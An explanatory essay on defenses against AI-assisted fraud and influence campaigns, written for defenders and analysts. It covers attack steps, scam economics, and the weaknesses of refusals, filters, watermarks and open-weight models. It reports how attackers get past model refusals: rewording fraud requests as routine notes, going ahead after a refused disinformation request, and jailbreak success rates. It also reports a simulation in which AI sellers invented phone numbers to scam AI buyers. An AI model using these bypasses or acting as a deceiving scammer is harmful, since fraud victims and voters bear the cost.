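# Defenses Against AI Misuse That Do Not Depend on How Capable the Attacker's Model Is

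## The steps of an AI-assisted attack

Generative AI is software that produces text, speech, images or video on request. Criminals and propagandists use it much as other people do, to write, translate, look things up and hand off routine work. Two of their main purposes are fraud, which means deceiving people or firms out of money, and influence operations, which try to shift what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind them. Both are much older than AI, and swindlers were working by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century.

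Protections against this misuse are either model-level safeguards or downstream defenses. A model-level safeguard is built into an AI model or the service that hosts it. Examples include refusing to write a phishing email, filtering the model's output, monitoring that leads the company to close an account, and watermarking generated images. A downstream defense operates where someone uses AI output against a target, such as a bank, a social platform, an inbox or a finance department. For example, a firm might phone its supplier before paying into a new account, or a platform might check who is buying its advertisements.

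An AI-assisted attack of either kind has six steps. The attacker must:

1. get a capable model
2. produce content
3. get accounts and reach
4. be believed
5. obtain the payment or action
6. keep the proceeds or the effect

An attacker who fails at the first step can still write by hand, but failure at any of the other five usually ends the attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three stages: the "ping" (cold contact), the "zing" (a strong emotion) and the "sting" (the extraction of money). These stages cover steps 2 to 5, but defenders can also act on steps 1 and 6.

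Two invented attacks illustrate the steps. In the invoice fraud, a criminal wants Corran Builders, a construction firm, to send its next $84,000 timber payment to a bank account he controls instead of to its usual supplier, Brandt Timber. This is authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal tricks victims into sending the money themselves. It is the type called malicious redirection, in which the victim means to pay a genuine party but the money goes to a criminal. In the other type, malicious payee fraud, the money goes to the party the victim meant to pay, but that party is a fraudster, such as a sham investment firm. In the fake-news campaign, a small team with a secret client wants voters in the town of Westhaven to believe, three weeks before a local election, that the mayor has agreed to close the hospital.

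### Getting a model and producing content

The Corran fraudster can open an account with a commercial chatbot. The model may refuse to write a fraudulent email, so he asks for a courteous note telling a customer about new bank details, the kind of note honest firms write every day. He can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run and alter on their own machine without the developer seeing. The supply of capable models has grown quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cited an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020; two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

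A refusal does not necessarily stop the attack. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own machines.

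AI changes the second step, producing content, more than any other. Current models write fluently in most major languages and in whatever register the user asks for. Mugglehead, a news site, reported an experiment from the International AI Safety Report 2026 in which 77 percent of participants mistook ChatGPT's writing for a human's. Voice cloning can reproduce a particular speaker. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes criminals using cloned voices to request wire payments and to imitate relatives in distress. Faking video has become easy enough for beginners to try. One ChatGPT user, probably in China, said they were a novice programmer and asked for simple steps to install software that swaps faces on live video. The model answered from the software's public documentation.

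Models also carry out long sequences of actions, such as searching, writing code and operating websites, with little supervision. In February 2026, they could complete software tasks that would take a programmer several hours, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. By the end of the year, the strongest models often finished tasks of a day or more. Criminals have used this ability to build profiles of victims from stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns*.

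The Corran fraudster can send an email in Brandt's house style with the right order number, then follow up with a call in the voice of Brandt's sales manager. In an afternoon, the Westhaven team can produce forty articles, a few hundred comments in the voices of worried parents and nurses, and a fake recording of the mayor. The fraudster still needs to know who supplies Corran and when the invoice is due, which probably means getting into somebody's mailbox. Models help with break-ins too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration had replaced technical skill as what separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

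### Getting accounts and reach

Content has to reach its targets through the distribution layer, which consists of platforms, ad systems, phone networks and messaging services. The fraudster needs a phone line and an email address that passes for Brandt's. The Westhaven team needs a website that looks like a local paper and social media accounts that real residents follow.

AI makes part of this easier. Anthropic's (2025) fraud cases include an AI-powered service for synthetic identities. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of users in China who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms. The group's work reports emphasized building believable everyday personas and keeping backup accounts. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to that campaign and a related one drew little or no engagement. A model can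 write a profile in seconds, but it cannot give the account five years of history or an audience. Operators sometimes get those in other ways. A Facebook page posing as the news outlet "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5", and the operators had probably acquired it from an unrelated supplier.

A case from a Russian network suggests that a post's reach depends heavily on the account that publishes it. A user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six accounts on X published one each. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI took this to mean that follower counts affected reach more than the AI text did. The evidence is limited because there were only six posts, their wording differed, and OpenAI sells text generators, so it has some interest in that conclusion.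 Still, the case is close to a natural experiment because the posts came from the same prompt but reached very different numbers of people.

Scammers face the same constraint and often pay to get around it. One operation, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency for young Indonesian men. It found them through paid social media ads, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where they received messages from human operators as well as automated ones.

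### Being believed

Better content helps the attacker most at this step, though whether the target believes the message also depends on things outside it. The email to Corran arrives in the week the invoice is due, comes from an address one letter away from the real one, and asks for something suppliers occasionally ask for. AI removes the clumsy grammar that might have made the accounts clerk pause and supplies the phone call that settles her doubts. She still cannot tell from the email whether the new account belongs to Brandt.

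Influence operators borrow credibility in a similar way. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated articles that appeared on African news websites under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators found nothing under that name in the Norwegian research register or the university's library, and the author's photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. They found 53 articles with his byline. The articles got further than the operation's Facebook pages, which had achieved little, because established sites published them. The Westhaven team would benefit from copying this tactic, since a story in a real regional paper would be more credible than invented nurses.

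### Obtaining the payment and keeping it

At the fifth step, the attack moves from content to action. Corran's clerk must have the authority to change a supplier's bank details, and the firm's rules must let her do it based on an email and a call. The transfer then passes through a bank, which sees the sum, the time and an account that Corran has never paid before. These details look the same whether a person or a model wrote the email. Attackers can also use AI to keep pressuring a hesitant victim. In the fake dating scheme, scammers used ChatGPT to write manipulative messages urging men to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. In Westhaven, the action is voting, sharing the hospital story or staying at home, and a resident who believes the story may still vote for the mayor.

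Then the criminal has to keep the money. It lands in an account in someone's name, often a money mule's. A money mule passes stolen funds along and may not know it. In March 2025 a senior citizen in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that appeared to come from the title company, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen and learned that its owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it. That year the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 such incidents and succeeded with 58 percent of it. The rate covers only cases that victims reported while there was still money to freeze.

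The Westhaven team has less to lose at this point, because nobody can undo the impression people already have the way a bank can return $84,000. Platforms may still remove the team's accounts, and the mayor can publish the hospital's contract. In the campaign against Takaichi, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days, by the operators' own count.

### What the crime figures can and cannot measure

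Nobody knows how many attacks follow these steps with AI's help. The FBI's complaint center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than the year before. Fraud accounted for about 85 percent of the losses. Investment scams took $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, the category that covers the Corran case, about $3 billion. For the first time, the bureau also reported how many complaints mentioned AI. There were 22,364, or 2.2 percent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of all losses.

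The AI figure is a poor measure of AI's role. It comes from a tag that means only that a complaint refers to artificial intelligence, so it mostly reflects what victims noticed. The clerk at Corran, for example, would report a fake invoice. Of 24,768 business email compromise complaints, 135 carried the tag, or about one in 180. That may be a fair count of the victims who suspected AI, but it is unlikely to show how many criminals used it.

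The bureau made a similar point about investment scams, where $632 million of the $8.6 billion carried the AI tag, and concluded that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. The gap alone cannot establish that, since it would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI. Case studies are better evidence. In another scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, criminals posed as lawyers recovering money for earlier victims. Their most common request to ChatGPT was for translation, and a good translation gives victims no sign of AI to report.

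The tag can also overcount. Someone who lost savings to a sham "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI even if the scammers had not used it. Where criminals did use AI, the figure includes the whole loss, even if the scam would have worked without it.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's AI-tagged losses scaled up for underreporting, with the same gaps.

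### Changing capabilities or adapting to them

The distinction between model-level safeguards and downstream defenses roughly matches one that Bernardi and colleagues drew using a causal chain. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, and that use causes an initial harm, which leads to wider impacts. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two links by changing which capabilities exist, who can get them and with what restrictions. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the damage at the later links. Bernardi and colleagues compared the two approaches to climate policy, in which mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway.

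They divided adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more expensive. For example, Corran might stop publishing the names of its suppliers and accounts staff. Defence lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds, for instance through training, warnings on suspicious emails or a second person's approval. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as when a bank freezes the $84,000. For elections, their examples include proof that a human is behind each account, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, a rerun of the vote.

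The line between modifying a capability and adapting to it is not always clear. A developer that labels the origin of everything its model generates is modifying a capability, while a newsroom that marks its own photographs as genuine is adapting, though the technology may be much the same. Not all adaptations will last, either. Bernardi and colleagues counted anti-phishing training and software that detects AI content as adaptation, along with rules about who may approve what. Training works only if Corran's clerk notices something wrong with the email, which gets harder as models improve. If a rule forbids changing a supplier's bank details without a call to the number already on file, she doesn't have to judge the email at all.

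## Testing whether a defense depends on the attacker's skill

Corran's rule about calling the number on file is a capability-independent defense, meaning one whose success rate does not fall when the attacker's text, voice, images or persuasion get better. It may still fail for other reasons. Three steps are enough to sort most defenses:

1. Find out what the defense checks. It may be the quality of the content, possession of a secret or device, a scarce resource such as an established account, elapsed time, or the attacker's payoff.
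2. Imagine an attacker who writes, speaks and looks exactly like the genuine party, and who is as persuasive as anyone can be. Decide whether the defense still blocks him.
3. Work out what this perfect impostor still needs, and whether AI makes it cheaper to get.

Training Corran's clerk to spot fake emails fails at the second step, because a perfect impostor sends exactly the email that Brandt Timber would have sent. Calling Brandt at the number in Corran's records passes, because even an impostor who can imitate the sales manager's voice can't answer the phone in Brandt's office. To receive the call, the impostor would have to take over Brandt's phone line or change the number in Corran's records. AI may help with breaking into those records, so Corran should guard them as carefully as its bank login.

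The same steps give these results for some other defenses:

| Defense | What it checks | Does it block a perfect impostor? | What he still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff to spot odd emails | Content | No | Nothing |
| Software that flags cloned voices | Content | No | Nothing |
| Passkey (a login key stored on the user's device) | Possession of a device | Yes | The device, or a flaw in the software. AI helps find flaws. |
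| Identity checks on advertisers | A scarce resource | Yes | A stolen or rented identity. AI helps forge documents. |
| Hold on a new payment | Elapsed time | Only if the victim or someone else has second thoughts | Patience, which AI makes almost free |
| Cap on transfers to new payees | Payoff | Yes, above the cap | More victims, whom AI makes cheaper to reach |

Testing only the main rule can miss the exceptions to it. A bank may require a passkey but let a caller who says he has lost his phone talk the help desk into a reset. A perfect impostor would call the help desk, so the second step has to cover everyone who can waive the rule.

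A defense can also check something other than what its name suggests. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten AI models play the seller in a marketplace scam, offering free patio furniture to anyone who paid a delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. The most guarded buyer wanted a sign that the seller could be found, such as a phone number or a full name, and paid in 21 percent of the conversations where the seller model went along with the scam. The other three buyers paid in 87 to 92 percent of those conversations.

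The guarded buyer's identity check could confirm only that a phone number appeared in the chat. The model Kimi made up a number in 16 of these conversations and got paid in all 16. DeepSeek did it in eight and got paid in all eight. In other conversations the seller gave in and agreed to payment on delivery, which protected the buyer because a seller can't deliver furniture it doesn't have, however fluently it writes. The payment rates are weak evidence about people, since the buyers were models whose instructions described a simulation, and each model played both sides. The phone number check would have the same weakness for a human buyer who never called the number.

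### Profit per contact

A defense can pass all three steps and still be too weak to stop anyone. For fraud, which criminals run for money, a short formula helps to judge this:

Profit per contact = p × V × (1 − s) − c − a

Here *p* is the chance that a target pays, *V* is the sum taken, and *s* is the share of payments that banks or others stop. The costs per contact are *c* for content and *a* for accounts. Better AI raises *p* and lowers *c*. It lowers *s* only if the people or systems stopping payments rely on judging content, and it lowers *a* only if it makes accounts cheaper to get or keep.

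The figures below are invented, with V at $2,000 throughout.

| Case | p | c | s | a | Profit per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1% | $0.50 | 0 | 0 | $1.50 |
| Before AI, 90% of payments stopped | 0.1% | $0.50 | 90% | 0 | −$0.30 |
| With AI | 0.3% | $0.05 | 0 | 0 | $5.95 |
| With AI, 90% of payments stopped | 0.3% | $0.05 | 90% | 0 | $0.55 |
| With AI, account cost added | 0.3% | $0.05 | 0 | $2 | $3.95 |
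| With AI, both defenses | 0.3% | $0.05 | 90% | $2 | −$1.45 |

Before AI, the scammer broke even when banks stopped 75 percent of payments, so stopping 90 percent would have put him at a loss. With AI, he still makes 55 cents when banks stop 90 percent, and they would have to stop just over 99 percent to make him lose money. The defense is durable because banks stop the same share of payments as before, but it is no longer enough on its own. Account costs alone don't stop him either, so both defenses are needed.

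A defense that leaves a scam profitable can still reduce the damage. Before AI, victims lost $2,000 per 1,000 contacts. With AI and a 90 percent stop rate, they lose $600 on average. But each contact now costs the scammer a tenth as much, and if he spends the same budget to contact 10,000 people, victims lose $6,000 in total.

The $2 account cost per contact depends on how long an account lasts. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. Workers often set up social media and dating profiles with purchased IDs that cost $70 to $100. If a platform closes an account set up with a $100 ID after 50 contacts, each contact costs $2. If the account survives 5,000 contacts, each costs two cents, and the scam in the last row of the table makes money again.

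The 5 cents for content probably favors the defender, since *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a personalized phishing email at $0.002 to $0.004. The tripling of p is harder to support. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, cites industry reports of click rates of up to 54 percent, against roughly 12 percent for traditional campaigns. Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long study in which 22 people chatted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. They complied with 46 percent of the AI's requests and 18 percent of the human's. That is a large gap in a small sample, and neither the click rates nor the compliance rates measure how many people would hand over their savings.

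Attackers may also stop before their profit reaches zero, or continue after it does. A criminal will give up sooner if another fraud pays better, and then the losses move to someone else. This is called displacement, when attackers respond to a closed route by moving to another country, platform, payment method or type of fraud. The Westhaven team doesn't need a profit because a client is paying. Higher account costs limit how many residents the team can reach on its budget, but they won't end the campaign while the client thinks it is worth the money.

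### When conversation costs almost nothing

The formula treats all contacts alike, but a scammer traditionally spent almost nothing on the first email and a great deal of time on the people who replied. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) used this difference to explain why scam emails are so implausible. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34 percent mentioned another West African country.

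In Herley's model, a scammer faces N people, of whom a share d are viable, meaning that they will go all the way to paying. Pursuing a viable person earns G, and pursuing anyone else wastes C. The scammer can't see who is viable, so he ends up pursuing a share t of the viable people and a share f of the rest. His expected return is:

N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

If he pursues everyone, t and f are both 1, and he profits only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If one person in 100 is viable, G has to be more than 99 times C. Herley guessed that perhaps one person in 10,000 or fewer falls for the Nigerian story, so the scammer has to screen out almost everyone else before they take up his time, which he does by sending a ridiculous email. A more plausible email would bring in more victims, but also many more people who correspond for a week and then see through it.

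Because of this screening, scammers leave most potential victims alone. Herley considered a scammer for whom G is 20 times C, in a population where one person in 100,000 is viable. If the scammer can tell whether a person is viable 90 percent of the time, his most profitable strategy is to pursue about 1 percent of the viable people. He ignores the other 99 percent because the conversations needed to find them would cost more than he would gain.

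Herley's argument is theoretical and relies on assumed distributions, without testimony from scammers to test them, but people who had done similar screening later described it to Gressel and colleagues. Workers had to learn a target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff did this work of making contact and building trust.

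AI can now do much of that work. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, about 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side. In one of Herley's examples, an attack costs $20. If a successful scam gains $2,000, a scammer who pays $20 per conversation can afford to pursue everyone only if about one person in 100 is viable. At 1.5 cents, one in 130,000 is enough. Squire's chats were short, and a romance scam that runs for weeks would cost more, but even at 100 times the cost, each conversation would be only $1.50.

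A scammer with such low costs has little reason to put off doubters. He can send a believable first email and pursue everyone who answers, including people who would once have been too much trouble. Many of those people may have thought their own caution protected them, when part of their protection was that scammers didn't think they were worth the time.

Herley also suggested giving scammers more false leads, or decoys. These lower the density of real victims, and in his model a tenfold drop in density can cut the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000. But decoys hurt the scammer by wasting his effort, and with AI he needs much less of it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which both the scammer and the decoys are AI agents. In that model, the scammer still loses money once decoys make up a large enough share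 of his contacts. A decoy that keeps the conversation going long enough can learn which mule account the scammer uses, and its operator can report the account so that the scammer has to replace it.

*Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates an AI decoy system and reports that scammers disclosed the information it sought in about 32 percent of engagements. However, a decoy has to pass as a real victim, so a scammer with a better model may spot more decoys. In a simulation, Satyam and colleagues found that the defender gains more when both sides improve at the same pace, but this result depends on the simulation's starting values.

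### Finding what is hard to replace

Payment accounts were also the weak point in the older business of selling goods through spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010 for *Click Trajectories*. They followed the links to shops selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the money.

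Several parts of the spam business were concentrated among a few providers. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domains advertised in the spam. But closing those domains would have achieved little, because a new one could cost less than a dollar and spammers could easily switch to another registrar. Hijacked computers to host the sites were even cheaper, at $5 to $200 per thousand.

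Three banks, however, handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods in the study. Few banks would knowingly take spammers as customers, and the researchers could not find a provider that would open an account in less than five days. Providers also held back part of the seller's revenue, which the seller could lose if there was trouble. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain transactions with the banks that served spammers. They thought a blacklist of these banks could be updated faster than spammers could find new ones.

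Brand owners and the card networks soon tried something similar, making test purchases, identifying the merchant account behind each shop and complaining to its bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs over two years during this period. When an account that had drawn a complaint went out of use, the program's next order cleared at the same bank in 11 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for accounts without complaints. The complaints weren't made at random, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

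The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. The campaign against counterfeit software covered every program and went after each new account the programs opened. One program told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a forum user wrote that all the software programs had closed.

Pharmacies proved harder to stop. In 2010 almost 90 percent of their card transactions carried the correct business code, but by the end of the study up to 70 percent carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some pharmacies demanded photo ID from new customers to keep investigators out, which also drove away real buyers. One affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment processors sharing blacklists to filter out test purchases.

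None of this depended on how well the spam was written, because a better advertisement would not have persuaded a bank to keep the account. Buyers of counterfeit pills mostly paid by card, and two networks carried most of those payments. But victims of APP fraud send bank transfers or cryptocurrency, often to mules recruited from the general public, so the supply of accounts may be much larger. Someone applying the third step to a payment defense should therefore find out how long it takes and how much it costs to replace a closed account.

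### Charging for email in computing time

Skill at impersonation doesn't help an attacker solve a computing puzzle, but puzzles still failed as a defense against spam. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring the sender of each email to solve one. The idea, known as proof of work, was that someone sending a few messages would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer sending millions would run out of computing time.

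*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculates how hard the puzzle would have to be, starting with a spammer who buys his own computers. If advertisers paid him 0.1 cents per email, as they had in the past, he could make a living by sending 2,000 emails a day from each machine. To limit each machine to that number, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to solve.

But spammers were already sending much of their mail through other people's insecure machines. If they controlled a million of these, reducing spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, by requiring a puzzle that took almost six minutes for each email. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit was only about four times normal use.

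Many honest users would have exceeded the stricter limit. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. When they counted mail by the day, the limit would have prevented 1.56 percent of customers from sending their usual mail. When they counted by the hour, which is fairer to people who switch on a computer and send a batch, it would have affected up to 13 percent. A workable scheme would have needed a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest users send and what spammers could send.

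Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure. CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* describes a 2006 reply by Debin Liu and Jean Camp, who proposed combining the puzzles with a record of each sender's past behavior. A spammer can't get a good record simply by hijacking more machines, since a computer that suddenly starts sending email is very likely to be sending spam.

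Proof of work failed because attackers could get the required resource more easily than the people it was supposed to protect. A platform would make the same mistake now if it required a long written application to open an account, because a scammer's model could write in seconds what would take an honest applicant an evening.

### Capabilities other than imitation

The perfect impostor is only better at talking, but AI agents can also act. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on how society can prepare for AI, warns that hackers may use agents to find previously unknown software flaws. A passkey does not stop an attacker who uses such a flaw to get around the login page. Anthropic found that orchestration now matters more than technical skill among the high-risk accounts it banned, which suggests that AI is supplying skills that attackers used to need themselves.

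Agents can also sustain long operations that a human attacker might abandon. A three-day payment hold used to give a fraudster a reason to move on to someone else, but a model can keep reassuring the victim at almost no cost. The hold still helps, but only if someone uses the time, such as the bank examining the receiving account or the victim mentioning the payment to a friend.

This probably affects the scam's economics most through accounts. Squire's experiment covered only the conversation, and a real scam would also need a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Agents that fill in forms, forge documents and keep dozens of profiles active could make some of this cheaper. If they cut the account cost in the worked case from $2 to 50 cents per contact, the scam would go from losing $1.45 per contact to making 5 cents, even if its messages were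 no more convincing.

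## Safeguards built into AI models

An attacker who uses a commercial model has to send every request to the company that runs it, so the company can sometimes stop him before he contacts anyone. Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for a hypothetical developer that wants to keep beginners from causing large-scale harm.

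### How the safeguards work

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it tends to decline harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, or another model rates them against written principles, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also attack their own models and train them to refuse the harmful requests that succeeded. Because the model learns a tendency from examples, it best handles requests that resemble the ones in its training. If the Corran fraudster asked outright for an email impersonating Brandt Timber to steal a payment, a commercial model would probably refuse.

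Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. In Clymer and colleagues' example, one filter checks each request before the model receives it. Another checks the request and the answer together, because a harmless-looking question can produce a harmful answer. Both filters record the exchange and can block it.

Account monitoring uses those records. The developer in the example suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the police. Misuse is easier to recognize across a whole account than in one message. For example, a polite note about new bank details may look ordinary until the account's history shows forty such notes in the names of forty suppliers, which could suggest fraud.

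Banning a user achieves little if they can quickly open another account, so some developers verify their customers' identities. A developer could do this through Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, for instance. Developers can also reserve sensitive abilities for customers they know. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its model GLM-5.3, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

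Watermarks let someone with the right software recognize a model's output later, but they don't block anything. An image generator can add one by making small changes to the pixels that people don't notice. One well-known design for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the model favor one half. Ordinary writing would use favored words about 50 percent of the time. If the watermark raises that to 70 percent, a 200-word article would contain about 140 favored words instead of 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one text in ten million. A 20-word phone message would contain about 14 instead of 10, and about one ordinary message in 17 has at least that many. In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) accordingly doubt that watermarks can identify fake emails and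 posts.

Simple editing can remove or weaken a watermark, and people can forge one (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Corran's clerk would also learn very little from a watermark. Honest suppliers use chatbots to write letters, so a marked email could be genuine, and an unmarked one could be a fake from a model that adds no mark. Unlike software that looks for signs of fakery in any file, a watermark detector works only if the generator adds a mark.

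Testers keep finding ways around safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, still get past them about half the time.

### Ordinary requests with a harmful purpose

Even a model that nobody could trick might help with the Corran fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it, which the model can't see. Their main example is phishing. An email about an urgent deadline that asks the reader to open an attachment is a normal office email. The harm is in the attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

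In the invoice fraud, the harmful part is an account number, and the model can't find out whose account it is. Brandt might really be changing banks. If one such request in 10,000 comes from a criminal, a model that refuses them all turns away 9,999 honest customers for each criminal. Better training won't help much, because honest and criminal requests can be identical.

The same problem arises in private life. Iofinova and colleagues asked several chatbots for a letter to a friend called Lisa, confessing to taking small amounts of cash from her wallet, and most wrote it. The letter is an apology if the user really took the money, but the user could also send it in someone else's name as a cruel trick.

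Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for single pieces of writing. Even then, some attackers reveal what they want, as when a user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi and it refused. A fraudster who has an AI agent read a stolen mailbox, register a lookalike web address and write to the accounts department gives the model much more evidence of intent. Safeguards may therefore work better in agents asked to carry out a whole attack than in chatbots asked to write one email, though the attacker still decides how much of the job to hand over.

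### Misleading stories without false statements

Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model never to state a falsehood would fail to prevent disinformation even if the training worked perfectly, because a campaign can use accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context separately. The Westhaven team could request an accurate summary of a council meeting about the hospital's deficit, then publish it under the headline "How Long Does the Hospital Have Left?"

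They based this partly on research into COVID-19 vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied which posts had made Americans less willing to be vaccinated. In experiments with 18,725 people, they showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline affected their intention to get the vaccine. The strongest predictor of a headline's effect was how far it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. They then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each link's predicted effect by its views.

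The links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. CIDRAP's *Study* (2024), a news report from a research center at the University of Minnesota, reports estimates that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-skeptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

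Many of the unflagged links came from mainstream news outlets. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Its headline implied that the vaccine was to blame, although the article said the cause was uncertain. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

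The study measured ordinary journalism, so it can't show that a covert campaign built on true stories would have the same effect. Some of the unflagged links may also have contained errors that nobody checked, and the totals are predictions of what people intended to do, extrapolated from a survey. Even so, the gap is so large that it would probably remain if the estimates were well off, and nearly all of it comes from differences in how many people saw the links. A model that refused to write anything false would have prevented only the smaller part of this harm, and the Westhaven team would still need an outlet with readers.

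### How soon open-weight models catch up

Safeguards also lose value when attackers can download a model of similar ability. The UK's AI Security Institute explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model, and refusal training is often easy to reverse.

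Several groups have measured how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of AI tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368.

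The research group Epoch AI tracks the same question in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) compared closed models with GLM-5.3 on hacking and related skills. By October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as open-weight, and its developer's checks on customers could no longer restrain anyone who had a copy.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
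|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model or the index changes. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, though criminals couldn't use those.

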